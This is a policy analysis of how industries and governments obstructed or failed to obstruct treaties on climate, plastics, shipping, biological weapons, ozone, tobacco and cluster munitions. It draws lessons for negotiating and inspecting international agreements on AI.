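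Brulle's account covers enough decisions to compare what the coalition wanted with what it got.

| Decision | What the coalition wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention, 1992 | No binding cuts | Won |
| US national climate plan, 1993 | Voluntary measures only | Won |
| Berlin conference, 1995 | No move towards mandatory cuts | Lost |
| UN response to the new scientific report, 1996 | Doubt about human influence on the climate | Lost |
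| US Senate resolution, July 1997 | Strict conditions on any treaty | Won |
| Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | No binding cuts | Lost |
| US decision on Kyoto, 2001 | Withdrawal | Won |

All four wins depended on the American government. Even the 1992 convention lacked binding cuts because other countries gave in to American demands. The three losses came at international meetings where most governments wanted to go further. The coalition therefore seems to have had little direct influence on the world's diplomats, and to have needed only one powerful country to refuse.

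The Senate resolution, known as Byrd-Hagel after its sponsors, passed by 95 votes to 0. It opposed any climate treaty that didn't also require action from developing countries or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. The coalition's chief executive, William O'Keefe, said it met members of Congress every week, and it worked with both sponsors to gather support.

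That is good evidence that the coalition helped, but much weaker evidence that it changed the outcome. Even if all five senators who didn't vote had favoured the Kyoto Protocol, at least 62 of the 95 who did would have had to change sides for it to be ratified. Senator Robert Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state, so he had reason to worry about what the treaty might do to mining jobs even without lobbying. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025) cites scholars who think conflicts within the US government almost entirely explain why it never ratified Kyoto. But lobbyists use such conflicts to influence policy, so lobbying and internal conflict overlap as explanations.

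The most striking document is a set of talking points from June 2001, three months after President George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol. Prepared for a meeting between officials and the coalition, it includes the line "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". The line may exaggerate the coalition's influence, since officials often flatter their guests and Bush had already opposed the protocol as a candidate in 2000. Still, governments very rarely admit in writing that a lobby influenced a treaty decision, and nothing comparable has come to light about AI.

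### How the climate talks lost their voting rule

UN bodies usually try to reach consensus and let members vote if that fails. The draft rules for the first UN climate conference, in Berlin in 1995, likewise allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC insisted on consensus for all substantive decisions.

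American lobbyists for private companies, including people from the Global Climate Coalition, advised delegates from the authoritarian governments of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The lobbyists passed them notes and whispered in their ears during meetings, in full view of the other delegations, and the delegates raised objection after objection. Eventually the chair, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada Oyuela, banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

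It is less clear whether the Saudis needed the lobbyists' advice. Farhana Yamin, a veteran of the talks, worries that she may have alerted the Saudi delegation to the opportunity herself, according to E&E News' *Oil kingdom and a ‘high priest’ stall action for 30 years*. As an oil exporter, Saudi Arabia had an obvious reason to want a veto anyway, so the lobbyists probably contributed more to its tactics than to its goal.

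Democracies also helped to block a voting rule for the climate conferences. The United States and France wanted financial decisions to require consensus, because the recipients of climate aid would otherwise outvote the donors. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for every decision, including financial ones, knowing that the donors would refuse. Governments never agreed on a rule, so the conferences have worked by consensus ever since.

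Governments have still reached major agreements by consensus, including the Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Chairs have also sometimes ignored objections, as in 2010, when the Mexican president of the talks overruled Bolivia. Depledge thinks the consensus rule has slowed progress and diluted many decisions. That is plausible, but it's hard to say by how much, because the largest emitters could have declined to join a stronger text adopted by a majority.

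*Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023) reports 45 acts of Saudi obstruction in open meetings at climate negotiations between 2012 and 2018. Typically, the delegation held up a topic that mattered to others until it won a concession on one of its own. For example, it slowed work on helping vulnerable countries adapt to climate change by linking that work to compensation for lost oil revenue. The count leaves out closed meetings and gives a repetitive speech the same weight as a blocked decision.

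Saudi delegations come mainly from the energy ministry, which has close ties to the state oil company, Saudi Aramco. Industry and the authoritarian government were therefore largely the same actor, so it makes little sense to ask which was responsible. Saudi Arabia has also had help from democracies. In 2018 the United States joined it, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" a scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Depledge and colleagues write that other countries benefit from hiding behind the Saudi position.

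The most recent climate conference, in the Turkish city of Antalya in November 2026, shows why counting vetoes can mislead. Saudi Arabia insisted on a passage promoting carbon capture, a technology that traps emissions from burning fossil fuels, while Russia refused any mention of fossil fuels themselves. The Turkish presidency's final draft gave both countries what they wanted. The EU, Britain, Norway, Panama and a group of the poorest countries then rejected it, according to Bloomberg's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026). Counting only these objections would put most of the blame on democracies, though they objected because two autocracies had already weakened the text.

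### The deadlock over plastic

In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution that would cover the whole life of plastic, "including its production, design, and disposal" (EIN Presswire, *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*). About 100 countries now want the treaty to address the growth of production. Saudi Arabia, the United States and other oil-producing countries oppose any limit on production, since companies make nearly all plastic from oil and gas.

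The dispute over voting repeated the one in Berlin. Draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others objected at the second session, in Paris in 2023. Delegates spent about two days on the issue without settling it, and in practice the talks have run by consensus.

The session in Geneva in August 2025 was supposed to produce the final text of the UN plastics treaty. Shortly before the deadline, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, circulated a draft with no limit on plastic production. Dozens of countries rejected it as too weak, while several oil producers thought it went too far. A revised draft also failed, and the session ended without an agreement on 15 August. During the talks, Reuters reported that the United States was sending memos to other governments urging them to refuse limits on production.

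The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, counted lobbyists for the fossil fuel and chemical industries on the official lists of participants.

| Session | Lobbyists counted |
|---|---|
| Nairobi, November 2023 | 143 |
| Ottawa, April 2024 | 196 |
| Busan, November 2024 | 220 |
| Geneva, August 2025 | 234 |

In Geneva, the lobbyists slightly outnumbered the delegates of the EU and its 27 member states combined. Nineteen lobbyists were part of national delegations, including those of Egypt, Kazakhstan, China, Iran and Chile, which let them attend meetings closed to observers. The total may be higher, because some participants don't disclose who they work for.

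These figures show that lobbyists had access, but they do little to explain the deadlock. The number of lobbyists rose by 64% in under two years, while Saudi Arabia held the same position throughout. President Biden's administration did change its position, signalling in August 2024 that it would support limits on production and retreating by November. Lobbying may have contributed to that retreat, but there was also a presidential election that month. Companies were also divided, since Unilever, Nestlé and other large users of packaging had joined a business coalition that wanted binding global rules.

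The talks resumed under a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, mostly in informal meetings. Observers and the media could not attend the September 2026 meeting in Bangkok, according to Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). Cordano has since written a guide for negotiators with optional wording for each article. One option would exclude plastic production, or at least the amount produced, from the treaty's scope. Another would let countries take any measures they consider necessary for national security, an exemption also found in AI agreements.

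A lawyer at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, said the guide "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list", according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The American plastics industry welcomed the guide as a step forward but still opposes an option to phase out products that contain harmful chemicals. Negotiators can delete any of this wording when they meet in Nairobi in March 2027. But an exclusion in the scope clause would do more damage than a weak article on production, because governments probably could not add limits later without amending the treaty.

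In The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair* (2026), Cordano told an interviewer that he believes an ambitious treaty "can be adopted through consensus". The EU has said it can't accept a treaty that deals only with waste, and the United States and Saudi Arabia won't accept limits on production. Unless one side gives way, consensus will produce another deadlock or a text so vague that each side can interpret it differently.

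### Threats before a shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can decide by majority vote, so one country can't block a rule alone. In April 2025 its members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would set a standard for cleaner fuel and charge ships for emissions above a limit, the first worldwide carbon price on any industry. The framework still needed formal adoption in October, by two-thirds of the voting parties to the IMO's pollution treaty.

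The Trump administration campaigned openly against the framework. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* in August, four cabinet members promised to defeat what they called a "Global Carbon Tax". A week before the October vote, three of the four threatened to impose visa restrictions and commercial penalties on governments that supported the framework, and to ban their ships from American ports. They also said they were considering sanctions on individual officials, TerraDaily reported.

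On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Offshore Energy (2025) instead reports that Singapore proposed the adjournment and Saudi Arabia called the vote. Delegates tried several times that morning to delay the decision, which may explain the difference.

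Support for the framework had fallen sharply since the spring:

April: 63 ÷ (63 + 16) = 80%

October: 49 ÷ (49 + 57) = 46%

The two votes were on different questions, and a government could want the framework but still prefer to wait. Even so, comparing them suggests the framework had enough support for adoption in April but not by October. The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that by lunchtime supporters could see they might not win convincingly. The adjournment may have prevented the framework's outright defeat.

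Some governments that had voted for the framework in April voted to delay it in October, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). The threats were made publicly between the two votes and were aimed at this decision, so they are the most likely explanation for at least some of the changes. They can't explain all of them, because China also switched, and it had much less to fear from American visa rules than a small island state did. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large merchant fleets, abstained while the rest of the EU voted to continue. If they had voted with the rest of the EU, the delay would still have passed by 57 to 51.

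Large container lines generally wanted a single global rule, but some of the biggest oil tanker companies had "grave concerns", according to *US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan* (Shakil and Baertlein, 2025). The American government sided with the tanker companies, but its statement was mainly about costs to American consumers and energy providers. No published document shows that tanker companies asked the government to threaten countries that backed the plan.

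Opponents also tried to change how the framework would take effect. Under the IMO's usual procedure, an amendment enters into force unless enough governments object. The United States and its allies wanted to require explicit acceptance instead, which would have let reluctant governments block the framework by doing nothing. Delegates nearly voted on this change before the Saudi motion ended the meeting, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO (2025).

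In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework. Algeria, Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and several other oil producers said it lacked the necessary consensus, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Members kept the framework at their spring meeting. University College London counted 59 countries that backed it and 51 that wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*.

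The American side still had reason to be confident. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the State Department named Saudi Arabia, Liberia, Panama and Argentina as partners in seeking alternatives. All but Saudi Arabia are democracies. Liberia and Panama also register a large share of the world's ships. Although IMO members have equal votes, states with more than half of registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing.

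On 4 December 2026 delegates postponed the decision again, to 2027. Saudi Arabia now proposes letting shipowners invest in projects that cut emissions instead of paying a charge, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). The case suggests that majority voting would not end obstruction. It prevents any single country from vetoing an agreement, but it also gives opponents a reason to pressure undecided governments one by one.

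### Inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, partly using a civilian drug research organisation as a front. In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol that would let them check one another's compliance.

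By the spring of 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft. It would have required governments to declare their high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and defence research. A new agency would have made short visits to declared sites, some chosen at random, and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with changes. Around 50 of them had just spoken in favour of finishing it. The negotiations required consensus, so the American refusal ended them. In December the United States also proposed abolishing the negotiating group, and the meeting considering the group's future adjourned for a year. Other governments could have concluded a treaty without the United States, as they did with the Kyoto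 Protocol, but they chose not to.

Mahley said the protocol would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". The drug industry was mainly concerned with protecting business information. A company may spend years developing a strain of bacteria that produces a medicine efficiently. An inspector who swabs a tank could collect enough genetic material to identify the strain, and the layout of the equipment might reveal how the company grows it. Companies also feared that a visit would look like an accusation. Russian inspectors had visited Pfizer sites in the United States in 1994 under a separate agreement, which made American drug makers more wary.

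The industry's association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits but accepted investigations based on specific evidence of a violation. American negotiators argued for similar limits, and the 2001 draft gave the host government a large say in what visitors could see. Britain and several other countries had held practice inspections and found that companies could protect most secrets by covering equipment, restricting samples and escorting the inspectors.

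Trade secrets therefore explain the draft's weak inspections better than the United States' rejection of it. PhRMA wanted a narrower protocol, while the Bush administration refused to have one. The administration gave another reason, that short visits to declared sites would not catch a determined cheat. Some independent scientists agreed. A small laboratory can make dangerous quantities of germs and be cleaned up quickly, and a cheat would not declare it.

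The American government also had secrets. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment on the open market. Officials called these projects defensive and legal. But the projects would have been hard to keep secret if the government had been required to declare its defence research and receive visitors, and other countries might not have believed the officials' explanation.

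Other governments also had objections. China, Iran and Pakistan wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, and Russia wanted definitions that could have restricted what inspectors might investigate. Any of them might have blocked the final text, but after the American announcement none of them had to decide whether to do so.

### Who opposed each agreement, and whether it mattered

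| Case | Main opponents | Means | Decision rule | Evidence that opposition changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | The Global Climate Coalition, US senators, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters | Lobbying, a Senate resolution, procedural objections | Consensus at the UN, two-thirds of the Senate to ratify | Strong for the missing voting rule, moderate for the coalition's effect on US policy |
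| Plastics | Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers, the United States, plastics makers | Refusal to accept production limits, objections to voting | Consensus in practice | Strong for governments, weak for lobbyists |
| Shipping | The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters, some tanker companies | Threats of penalties, a motion to adjourn | Simple majority to adjourn, two-thirds to adopt | Strong for the threats as a whole, weak for any single country's vote |
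| Biological weapons | The United States and its drug makers; China, Iran, Pakistan and Russia with separate demands | Withdrawal of American support | Consensus | Conclusive for the US government, moderate for drug makers |

In all four cases, the opponents included the American government or Senate, companies, and authoritarian governments, but they did not always cooperate. Lobbyists and Gulf delegates worked together openly in the climate talks, and the United States and Saudi Arabia sought the same delay at the IMO. But in the biological weapons talks, Iran and the United States wanted nearly opposite changes to the text.

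In most of these cases, removing one opponent might not have changed the result. The plastics talks would still have faced opposition from Russia, Iran and, since 2025, the United States if Saudi Arabia had not opposed them. Kyoto would still have needed 67 votes in a Senate that distrusted it, even without the Global Climate Coalition. Concern about the secrecy of American defence research might have been enough to defeat the biological weapons protocol even if drug makers had supported it. The result in the shipping case, however, probably would have been different without American opposition, because the framework had a large majority before the American threats.

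Companies were rarely the only obstacle at the final stage. They had more effect earlier, when a government was forming its position or delegates were arguing over procedure. Researchers learned of some of this influence only years later, from archives and interviews. For example, a study of the Kyoto talks written in 1998 would have missed the 2001 talking points.

These cases can't show how often opposition succeeds, because they were chosen as examples of its success. Treaties on tobacco and the ozone layer were adopted despite opposition from strong industries. The four cases also aren't independent. The Bush administration rejected both Kyoto and the biological weapons protocol in 2001, and the Trump administration led or joined the opposition in both of the recent cases. Because the four cases involve only two American presidents, they are weaker evidence about democracies in general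 than they seem.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Biological inspections are the closest parallel to inspecting AI developers. Both would give outsiders access to commercially valuable secrets, and both involve technology that is useful for medicine and for weapons. But drug companies tried to keep routine inspectors out, whereas Anthropic has admitted outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. A government that cited trade secrets to refuse AI inspections would have a weaker case if the companies that owned the secrets had already admitted outside evaluators.

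AI inspectors would also have far fewer sites to visit than inspectors under the biological weapons protocol, which would have had to cover factories and laboratories all over the world. A handful of companies in two countries build the most advanced AI models. But an AI agreement would depend much more on those two countries taking part. Europe's emission cuts under Kyoto had some value even after the United States left, whereas AI inspections without either country would check very little.

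Delay is also more harmful in AI than in shipping. Large ships last about 25 years, so a two-year postponement affects only the ships that owners order in the meantime. In AI, companies can release several generations of models in two years. Governments agreed to negotiate the plastics treaty eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they still have not agreed on a text. Opponents of AI rules would not need to defeat an agreement if they could use procedural objections to delay it until newer technology had made its rules outdated.

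State rivalry is likely to be a stronger obstacle to agreements on AI than it was in any of these cases. Plastic gives no country a military advantage. Biological weapons might, but governments had renounced them decades before the inspection talks, so inspections mainly threatened governments' secrets. The leading powers intend to keep building military AI, and an inspector might find something those powers want to use.

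Finally, the harm from AI is much harder to measure. Shipping produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and a regulator can charge for each tonne, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. The Global Climate Coalition had to attack a growing body of evidence to defend its position, and in 1996 governments endorsed the scientists' report anyway. Opponents of AI rules can truthfully say that experts disagree about how large the risks are.

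## Earlier agreements that passed against opposition

Governments have also adopted treaties that powerful industries or armies resisted. The world's largest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals eventually supported limits on its own product. Tobacco companies failed to stop a health treaty, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions went ahead without the biggest military powers. The approaches that worked in those cases might also protect an agreement on AI, although some depended on conditions that AI lacks.

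### Why DuPont changed sides on ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it lobbied for delay, and in 1980 it helped found an industry group to resist further regulation. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

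Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, followed both decisions closely enough to compare their possible causes.

| Period | Science | Regulation DuPont expected | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Forecasts of ozone loss fell to 2–4% | Little, under President Reagan | Stopped funding research on substitutes |
| 1985–1986 | British scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but its cause was in dispute | Strict American rules, after officials spoke of an 85% cut | Supported a worldwide limit |
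| 1987–1988 | Measurements tied chlorine to the hole, and a panel found losses over the northern hemisphere | Faster cuts under a new treaty | Announced an end to production |

In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas gave the company's own explanation, that its view had evolved with the best available scientific evidence. That fits the 1988 decision, which senior managers made less than a week after the panel reported. It fits 1986 less well, because although DuPont's scientists had calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone losses, nobody had yet proved what caused the ozone hole. In 1987 the company still told Congress there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace.

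Profit explains why DuPont could afford to change its position, but not when it did so. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, when the United States banned them in most spray cans and left producers with too many factories. DuPont already knew of possible substitutes. It dropped them because customers would not pay much more while CFCs remained legal, and a worldwide limit would remove that obstacle. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the commonest CFCs, with less competition. With invented figures for volume and profit margins, the change might look like this:

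CFCs: 100 tonnes × $1,000 × 5% profit = $5,000

Substitutes: 40 tonnes × $7,000 × 10% profit = $28,000

DuPont would sell less than half as much and earn more than five times the profit, as long as the law also stopped its competitors from selling the cheaper product. It was also well placed to win the market for substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and had the largest research programme of the late 1980s.

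The biggest change by 1986 was in the regulation that DuPont expected. The threat of American rules also explains why it wanted a treaty. When the United States acted alone on spray cans, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market while European companies kept selling. An international limit would also bind the Europeans, and DuPont preferred a slower treaty to a faster American ban.

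Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the science, the politics and the economics were all necessary. They recommend looking for such alliances of "the green and the greedy" elsewhere, because regulation rarely hurts every company in an industry equally.

AI companies are divided too, but DuPont's change of position would be hard to repeat. CFCs were a barely profitable part of a company with many other products, whereas advanced models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A safer model could replace a dangerous one, but buyers have no accepted measure of which is safer. The legal pressure is easier to reproduce, because a developer that expects strict rules at home has a reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors. A light federal law that overrode American state laws would remove much of that pressure.

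### Trade limits and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 at first required only a 50% cut in five CFCs and a freeze on three related chemicals. Governments then tightened it repeatedly. Its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members in the chemicals it lists. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes a further pressure on exporters. A country's official consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member, its consumption counted as 100 tonnes instead of 70. Exporting countries therefore had a reason to persuade their customers to join.

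A trade threat works only if other governments believe it, and carrying it out usually hurts both sides. Barrett (2000) argues that the treaty members' threat was credible because, without trade restrictions, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' work. When Russia later threatened not to comply, an implicit threat of trade restrictions helped persuade it to comply. Barrett also warns that such measures probably conflict with the World Trade Organization's rule against discrimination, although no government had complained when he wrote.

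Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. They had argued that rich countries caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In Barrett's view, the payments also made the trade threat fair to countries that had little interest in protecting it.

However, the fund depends on its donors. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million was new money. The package covers 41% to 57% of the need, which experts had estimated at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Congress has halted American contributions, which historically made up a quarter of the fund's revenue, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026). The same paper reports that American manufacturers still support the treaty, partly because they could lose access to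 foreign markets if the United States failed to comply.

An AI agreement could copy the trade limits by barring its members from selling advanced chips to developers in non-member countries, or by closing their markets to untested models. If the United States and China joined, the threat of these restrictions would be serious for almost any other country. If the United States stayed out, the members would be threatening the country that supplies many of their chips and models. They might lose more than the United States would, so by Barrett's reasoning, few governments would believe the threat.

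A fund would be easier to copy. It could pay for testing staff and computing power in poorer countries, which would counter the suspicion that rich countries use "safety" to deny them technology. But few developers of advanced AI work in those countries, so the fund would do more to win support for an agreement than to reduce danger directly.

The ozone treaty also shows the risk of relying on an industry's technical solutions. Governments never seriously considered searching for substitutes themselves, so chemical companies' research determined which cuts looked feasible. Falkner calls this influence "technological power". Many companies chose hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments had to correct this with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which 176 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified, according to allAfrica. If AI companies design the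 tests that a treaty relies on, governments may discover years later that the tests missed something important.

### How governments shut out the tobacco industry

In the 1990s, lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. The World Health Organization (WHO) appointed a committee of experts to search them for evidence that the companies had interfered in its work, and the committee reported in July 2000. It found that companies had secretly used consultants with ties to WHO, tried to turn other UN agencies against WHO's tobacco programme, and used a growers' association to lobby developing countries. They had also campaigned against a study of second-hand smoke by WHO's cancer agency. The committee thought the companies had done significant harm, but it could not measure how much.

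Negotiations on a tobacco treaty began three months later, so delegates knew what to watch for. In 2001 three of the largest companies launched a voluntary code on marketing, but governments kept working on binding rules. They adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control by consensus in May 2003, after the United States dropped its objections. The convention requires comprehensive limits on advertising, though only as far as a country's constitution allows. More than 180 parties have joined, but the United States, which signed the convention, has never ratified it.

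Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments to protect health policy "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry" (quoted in *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*, 2025). Later guidelines recommend that governments meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, disclose those meetings and refuse partnerships. WHO (2025) describes the article as a way to stop the industry's access to decision-making from seeming normal.

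Governments have applied it unevenly. In the *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025), which campaign groups compile, scores worsened in 46 countries and improved in 34. Governments named industry interference as their main challenge that year, according to the index. WHO's *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* (2026), a synthesis of six interviews with campaigners, found that companies use similar tactics everywhere and succeed most where institutions are weak. Form of government does not seem to determine how much interference a country has. Brunei, an absolute monarchy, and Iran rank near Finland and the Netherlands among the countries with the least interference.

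It is much harder to tell whether Article 5.3 changed any health policy. The Maldives removed duty exemptions for cigarettes in 2024, as BMJ (2025) reports, and campaigners gave the country an award for applying the article. But the index counts benefits to the industry as interference, so removing one improves a country's score whatever the reason. Governments that already want strict tobacco laws are also more likely to avoid the companies. A better test would compare countries before and after they adopted rules on meetings, and compare them with similar countries that did not adopt such rules.

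Evidence on whether the convention as a whole reduced smoking is mixed. In 2017, Shannon Gravely and colleagues found that smoking fell more in countries that had fully adopted more of the convention's main measures. In 2019, Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that the worldwide decline in cigarette consumption did not speed up significantly after 2003. Both findings can be right, because many governments joined the convention without carrying out its measures.

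AI regulators could not treat developers this way without losing information they need. WHO's guidelines assume that the tobacco industry's interests can never be reconciled with public health, since even normal use of cigarettes kills. AI systems, however, have many beneficial uses. Regulators could still adopt the rules on meetings. They could publish a record of each discussion, require companies to hand over evidence, and exclude them from the meetings where officials decide what the rule should be.

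### Banning cluster munitions without the largest armies

A cluster munition scatters bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In November 2006, supporters of a ban could not get agreement to negotiate one in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that decides by consensus and now handles autonomous weapons. Norway invited willing governments to meet in Oslo three months later. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted a treaty in Dublin that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It took effect in 2010, and about 110 states are parties.

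| Government | Position | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Outside | No large-scale use since Iraq in 2003; supplied Ukraine from 2023 |
| Russia | Outside | Extensive use in Ukraine since 2022 |
| Ukraine | Outside | Use against Russian forces |
| China | Outside | No confirmed recent use, but has kept its stockpile |
| Britain | Party | Used them in Iraq in 2003, then destroyed its stockpile |
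| Lithuania | Left in March 2025 | Said it needed them to deter Russia |

The treaty had its clearest effect on its members. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million bomblets. Some of these governments might never have used the weapons anyway, but Britain had used them only five years before the Dublin conference.

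There is also some evidence that the ban on cluster munitions affected countries that had not joined it. Several countries barred investment in companies that made the weapons, and in 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them. It cited falling orders and political difficulty in getting sales approved. The treaty probably contributed to that difficulty, but so did reports of civilian deaths from American cluster bombs in Yemen. The effect was too weak to stop the United States from sending cluster munitions to Ukraine when Ukraine ran short of shells in 2023, despite objections from allies that had joined the ban.

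Supporters of the ban on cluster munitions later used the consensus rule themselves to block a weaker agreement. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia, China and India, returned to the original forum to seek an agreement that would have allowed many newer cluster munitions. About 50 governments refused because it would have made those weapons look acceptable. The strict treaty had given them a standard to defend, even though only some states had joined it.

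Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons could use the same route if the talks in Geneva fail, but compliance would be harder to check. Inspectors can count and destroy bomblets, but an army could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous by changing its software, so destroying stockpiles would be much weaker evidence of compliance.

### Opening lobbying and drafting to view

A lobbying register could make some influence on AI agreements easier to detect. The EU requires lobbyists to register before they can meet commissioners and senior officials, and publishes records of many of these meetings. Those records helped campaigners count Meta's contacts and the industry's spending on digital policy. An international register would also have to cover meetings in national capitals, where ministries form their positions, and list company employees who sit in government delegations, as some did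 at the plastics talks.

Registration is easy for large companies but can burden small campaign groups. A company can also work through a trade association or a think tank whose donors are harder to trace. Even a complete register would miss structural power, which works without meetings. Daugirdas similarly notes that, in international organisations generally, private actors' presence is easier to demonstrate than their impact.

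Published drafts make it easier to trace who influenced an agreement, especially if they identify who proposed each change. Researchers could trace part of the EU's code of practice to Google and Microsoft because they had both the drafts and the companies' letters. The record of the Strasbourg negotiations is still confidential, so researchers can't tell who removed the treaty's protection for whistleblowers.

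However, openness can make agreement harder. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in 2004 that negotiators who bargain in public have more reason to take uncompromising positions to impress people at home. Officials in Strasbourg gave a similar reason for closing the drafting group. Governments could publish each draft immediately and release the names behind the amendments a year or two later. This would leave negotiators some room to compromise, but campaigners would learn who weakened a clause too late to stop it.

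### Conflict-of-interest rules for experts

WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, adopted in 2016, sets rules for its dealings with companies, foundations, campaign groups and universities. WHO must examine an organisation's interests and funding before working with it, and it publishes information about these partners in a register. It refuses to work with the tobacco and arms industries. Daugirdas notes that developing countries wanted the rules partly because the Gates Foundation had decided which projects nearly all of its money would fund.

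The framework can expose a conflict of interest or stop a particular partnership, but WHO still depends heavily on donors that decide how it may spend their gifts. There is little evidence that the framework has changed the content of WHO's health advice, so it is a better model for procedure than for results.

Members of the UN's AI panel already have to disclose conflicts of interest. A stricter rule could bar experts from writing the conclusions on a company's products if they own shares in it or recently worked for it, but still let them give evidence. The rule should also cover ties to governments, because an expert employed by a ministry may be under just as much pressure.

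Such a rule would shrink an already small pool of experts. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked at the companies that build them or have used those companies' money and computers for research. If the panel excluded them all, it might miss a technical mistake that an insider would notice at once. Having them disclose their ties and step aside from some of the work would preserve more knowledge than excluding them, but readers would have to trust the remaining members to correct for bias.

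Governments could supervise the bodies that write technical standards. More than 100 countries had adopted the International Accounting Standards Board's rules by 2010, while critics complained that the private board lacked non-commercial members. It then came under a monitoring board controlled by states, according to Daugirdas. Governments could supervise AI standards bodies in a similar way, but the supervisors would need their own experts to recognise a weak standard.

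Limiting companies' influence does not always make the rules safer, because a company can want more restraint than a government does. Early in 2026 the American defence department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to limits the company had placed on the use of its AI. A conflict-of-interest rule should therefore let negotiators hear a company's warnings even when it bars the company from drafting the agreement.

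### Majority votes

Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), members must first seek consensus on faster cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision then binds every member, usually after six months.

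Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, so that a proposal needs 100 votes. A proposal supported by 92 developing and 15 developed countries would get 107 votes but still fail, because fewer than half of the developed countries support it. Neither group can impose a decision on the other, and no single country can block a decision.

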